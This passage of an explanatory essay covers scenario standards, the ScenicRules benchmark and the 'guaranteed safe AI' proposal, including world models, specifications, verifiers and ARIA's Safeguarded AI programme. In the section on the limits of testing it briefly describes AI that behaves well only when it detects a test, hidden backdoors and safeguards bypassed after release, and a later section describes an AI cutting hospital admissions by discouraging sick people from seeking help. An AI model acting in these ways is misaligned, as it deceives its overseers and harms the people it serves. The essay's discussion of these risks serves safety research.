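A common language for scenarios does not require anyone to test with them. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating the safety of automated driving during development. ASAM designed OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0 to support the standard, but ISO 34502 is guidance and applies only to limited-access highways, so it would not cover the pedestrian scenario at GoMentum. The World Economic Forum's framework is also advisory. Binding rules exist for narrower cases. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires track tests, including one in which another vehicle cuts in, for the approval of systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's input. UN negotiators had aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving by mid-2026.

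### Ranking requirements that conflict

A car that never set off would have met the 2.5-metre requirement in every GoMentum test. A useful specification must therefore also require the car to make progress towards its destination, and probably to obey traffic rules and give passengers some comfort. These requirements can conflict. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. The car broke a rule about staying in its lane to obey a more important rule against hitting people.

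The ScenicRules benchmark, published in February 2026, combines Scenic scenarios with "rulebooks", which are sets of requirements ranked by priority, with ties allowed. The idea came from outside Berkeley, but VeHICaL's researchers knew of it by October 2019, when their meeting agenda included a talk on rulebooks by Nok Wongpiromsarn. Wongpiromsarn was then at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and later co-authored ScenicRules. The ScenicRules paper acknowledges later grants but not the VeHICaL award.

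To score a run, the researchers give each requirement a weight of 2 to the power of the number of requirements ranked below it, then add up the weights of those the car violates. A higher score is worse, and violating one requirement always adds more than violating everything ranked below it. Suppose a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above staying in lane, and staying in lane above a smooth ride, so the weights are 4, 2 and 1. A car that swerves sharply out of its lane but hits nothing scores 3, while one that stays smoothly in lane but hits someone scores 4.

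The full benchmark has 19 requirements in seven groups, and users can reorder the groups. For an ambulance on duty, progress might rank above staying on the correct side of the road. The benchmark also has 200 common scenarios, selected to represent several thousand combinations of manoeuvres, and 27 near-accident scenarios from Californian collision reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, turned summaries of these reports into Scenic programs, which typically needed only minor corrections.

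The researchers used VerifAI to look for failures in two simple driving programs, one with hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. Depending on the program and the scenario type, between 77% and 99% of runs violated at least one requirement. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a run counts as a failure even if the car only drifts from the centre of its lane, and neither program is a commercial driving system. The combinations of violations are more informative. In a scenario where an oncoming car turns left across the test car's path, the test car failed to yield and crashed in one run, and avoided the crash by swerving off the drivable road in another.

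Chang and colleagues also checked whether their default ranking matches human judgement, using a dataset in which people compared pairs of possible paths through the same situation. The rulebook matched the majority preference about 81% of the time. This is close to the best one could expect, since a typical annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time. The test left out progress and comfort because the dataset could not support them, so it did not examine the trade-off between safety and making progress.

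Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the researchers required only the car's centre, not the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 comparisons. In another case, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default rulebook favoured an evasive manoeuvre to restore the clearance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation.

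## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed extending this kind of verification to AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people. The paper, written by 17 researchers, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that several groups were already pursuing. It names the 2022 version of the verified AI agenda as a central example. Sanjit Seshia is a core author, along with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is a contributing author. The paper is a position paper that presents arguments and a research plan but no new proofs or experiments.

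A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it never breaks a rule or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Producing the guarantee takes three components, which match the parts of the braking example:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. It corresponds to the environment model E.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It corresponds to the requirement Φ.
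- The verifier performs the verification step. It checks the AI against the specification in the world model and produces evidence that others can audit.

In the braking example, the verifier also had to analyse the car's neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues allow developers to avoid this by having the verifier check the AI's outputs before they take effect and let through only those that pass, so nobody has to understand how the AI produced them.

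The proposal's self-driving car example uses tools and ideas that VeHICaL's researchers built or knew well. The specification is a rulebook, and Scenic is one way to write the world model. The car also has the monitors and backup system that the verified AI agenda calls for, and the backup follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support an estimate of how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to intervene, they say, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

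Very capable AI raises further problems. Some people will attack the system. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is almost impossible to find without knowing the trigger. Powerful AI will change the conditions in which people use it. And a system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

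Advanced AI differs most from TaxiNet in that it might treat a test differently from normal operation. TaxiNet had no way to do this, so engineers learned something from each extra test. A system that could tell the difference might pass any number of tests and still be dangerous. A proof that covers every input avoids this problem, as long as the world model includes the inputs that the system will really meet. The argument is convincing on the limits of testing, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend investing in both testing and proof.

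### The world model

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, where a specification holds in every possible world and so no model is needed. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

Where the environment is well understood or controllable, engineers can write the model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built models at level 4 or 5 and cite Berkeley's TaxiNet and GoMentum studies as examples. That rating is too high for those two studies, and level 3 at most seems fairer. Nobody has proved that either simulator is a sound simplification of physics, and the GoMentum researchers concluded that theirs was not accurate enough to yield guarantees about the real car. The TinyTaxiNet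 proof replaced the camera with a trained image generator, which is a level 1 model.

A proof can still be useful if the world model is slightly wrong. Suppose the proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, which take less than 17 minutes at one step per second. The true probability could be much higher, because many errors in a model are harmless. Guaranteeing 99% over the same period would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000.

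Shorter deployments help, since the guarantee over 100 steps is 90%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited time, then verifying it again before it continues. But over ten 100-step periods in a row, the guarantee falls back to 37% unless the checks in between catch errors in the model. Estimating ε also requires comparing the model with reality, which the GoMentum researchers did for only four track runs.

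Critics doubt that the physical world can be modelled adequately. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about initial conditions. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that one proposal involving human biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

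Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, so researchers would have to infer them from data. Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that an AI can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate models must be possible. This second reply is weak because a safety proof must rule out every harmful plan, which takes a better model than an AI needs to find one that works.

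Proponents' most general reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and useful, because a regulator can challenge an explicit assumption and a monitor can sometimes check it. But making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more likely to be true, and people who hear the word "guaranteed" may forget that the guarantee depends on it.

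In a reply under Dickson's essay, a commenter who is evidently Steve Omohundro, another of the 17, argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This is a good answer for locks, chips and software, but it doesn't help with pedestrians or human cells, which nobody designed. Another commenter, who strongly favours software that carries its own proofs, still called the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

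### The specification

The scale for specifications runs from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, a complete statement of everything humans might want. "Stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian" is at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties.

"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to write. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world and the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it *believes* is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

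A measurable substitute for harm can also become unreliable when an AI optimises hard for it. Suppose a health service tells an AI to minimise hospital admissions. In normal times, fewer admissions may well mean healthier people, but the AI could also reduce admissions by discouraging sick people from seeking help. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A specification for a powerful AI therefore has to be more accurate than one for a weak AI.

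Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with systems that don't need a definition of harm, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. For harder cases, they repeat the verified AI agenda's advice to specify the behaviour of the whole system. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. They say that most approaches to AI safety need a formal objective, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. That is fair, but a flawed specification does more damage when it comes with a valid proof, because the proof gives people a reason to stop looking for the flaw.

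### Learning what people want and how they behave

Another option, which VeHICaL's researchers also worked on, is to learn the specification from people. In their 2019 slides, Seshia and colleagues describe work by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha, Ho and others on inferring logical rules from demonstrations. In the example, someone crossing coloured tiles must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. Anyone who steps on a blue tile must also step on a brown one before going to yellow.

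A score that depends only on the current tile can't express the rule about blue tiles, because the rule depends on where the person has already been. A logical formula can express it, and engineers can combine that formula with other rules and pass it to a verifier. But the demonstrations may not show which formula is right. If nobody in them steps on a blue tile, they fit a task without the rule equally well. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Vazquez-Chanlatte's 2018 work among the ways to learn a safety specification.

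VeHICaL's researchers also modelled how people behave, which matters for the world model. In 2016, Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan assumed that a driver is more likely to choose an action the more they value it, with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the action's value to that driver. Suppose an attentive driver values braking for a car that edges into the lane 1.4 more than carrying on, and a distracted driver values it 1.4 less. The attentive driver then brakes about 80% of the time and the distracted driver about 20%.

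A self-driving car that is unsure whether another driver is attentive can edge towards the other driver's lane and watch the response. If the driver brakes, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive rises from 50% to 80%. The car's controller earns a reward for reducing its uncertainty as well as for making progress, so it sometimes makes such moves to learn about the driver.

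Models like this will sometimes be wrong about a particular person. Andrea Bajcsy, Claire Tomlin and others therefore multiplied the value by a confidence factor, β, which the robot keeps re-estimating. The attentive driver in the example brakes 80% of the time when β is 1, but braking and carrying on become equally likely as β falls to 0. If people stop behaving as the model predicts, β falls, the predictions spread out, and the robot has to plan for more possibilities. The robot can then respond to errors in its model at run time, though the resulting safety is only probabilistic.

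The slides also list a 2019 paper by Carroll, Shah, Ho and others, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, whose subject connects VeHICaL to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers also want to infer people's goals from their behaviour and build systems that work well with imperfect humans. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss one such method, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows, so the AI has to learn it from the person. They warn, however, that even unlimited data about someone's behaviour usually fits several different goals, and that the results are very sensitive to assumptions about how people choose. Harm is also much harder to define than rules about coloured tiles.

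### The verifier

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier does a finite search and gives a formula for how much the search has left uncovered. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold in the world model. A proof that the probability is zero also counts as level 9. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

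Falsification with VerifAI falls well below that. Randomly varied tests are at level 3, and a search that uses earlier results to choose the next test is at level 4. Random tests can also give a limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence, as in the TaxiNet example, but level 9 requires one that is certain. The three case studies fit on the scales roughly as follows, though Dalrymple and colleagues did not rate them this way:

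| Case | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerifAI's tests of TaxiNet | 3 at most | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Simulated tests for GoMentum | 3 at most | 3 | 3 |
| Proof for TinyTaxiNet | 1 for the camera images | 3 | 9 |

None of them combines a strong verifier with a strong world model.

Some object that formal proof takes too much expert labour. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits are more fundamental, and proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That result concerns the worst case, and current tools settle most of the competition problems even though the problem Reluplex solves is also NP-complete.

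Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that AI should do the labour. An AI that only interacts with a proof checker needs little knowledge of the outside world, so they consider it fairly safe to train. The 2024 reply to Dickson predicted that AI would reach PhD level at proving theorems by 2026, and this prediction has held up well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

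### Machine-written proofs for 123 libraries

The next month, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced similar progress on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. The team turned existing fuzz tests into claims that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs. Claude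 wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

Fuzz testing, a kind of falsification, is at level 4 or 5 on the verifier scale, and the proofs are at level 9. The guarantee covers single-threaded programs running on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux behaviour. The libraries may have other bugs, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

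Of the three components, the verifier benefits most from proofs that are easier to produce. Anthropic and Theorem took a simple specification from the existing tests, and their world model described a processor and an operating system that people had designed and documented. Engineers who model pedestrians for a self-driving car have neither advantage. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, likewise find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

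AI can also help write world models and specifications, and language models already turn collision reports into Scenic programs. But this help is less dependable than its help with proofs. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense proofs, because the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. No such program can reject a world model that leaves out something important, or a specification that misses what people wanted.

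The proofs also concern software that people wrote, not Claude itself. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI-assisted verification of software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who made only verified tools could not compete with those who made generally capable AI. A law could remove that disadvantage. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, calls for a ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring bounds, but not necessarily proofs, since drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials.

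### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has committed £59 million to a program that David Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, now directs. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. The program's leaders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

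The program has since changed a great deal. ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team. In a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI progress would probably soon supply many of the same capabilities (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the program's first priority. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers to be less likely than before.

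ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to a failure to model the physical world. The program has still moved from the kind of system VeHICaL studied to software, where world models are easiest to write. Ammann wants to return to physical systems as the tools improve, but the program ends in late 2027. She expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Part of the program therefore funds ways for people to audit these, for instance by showing them hidden assumptions and counterexamples.
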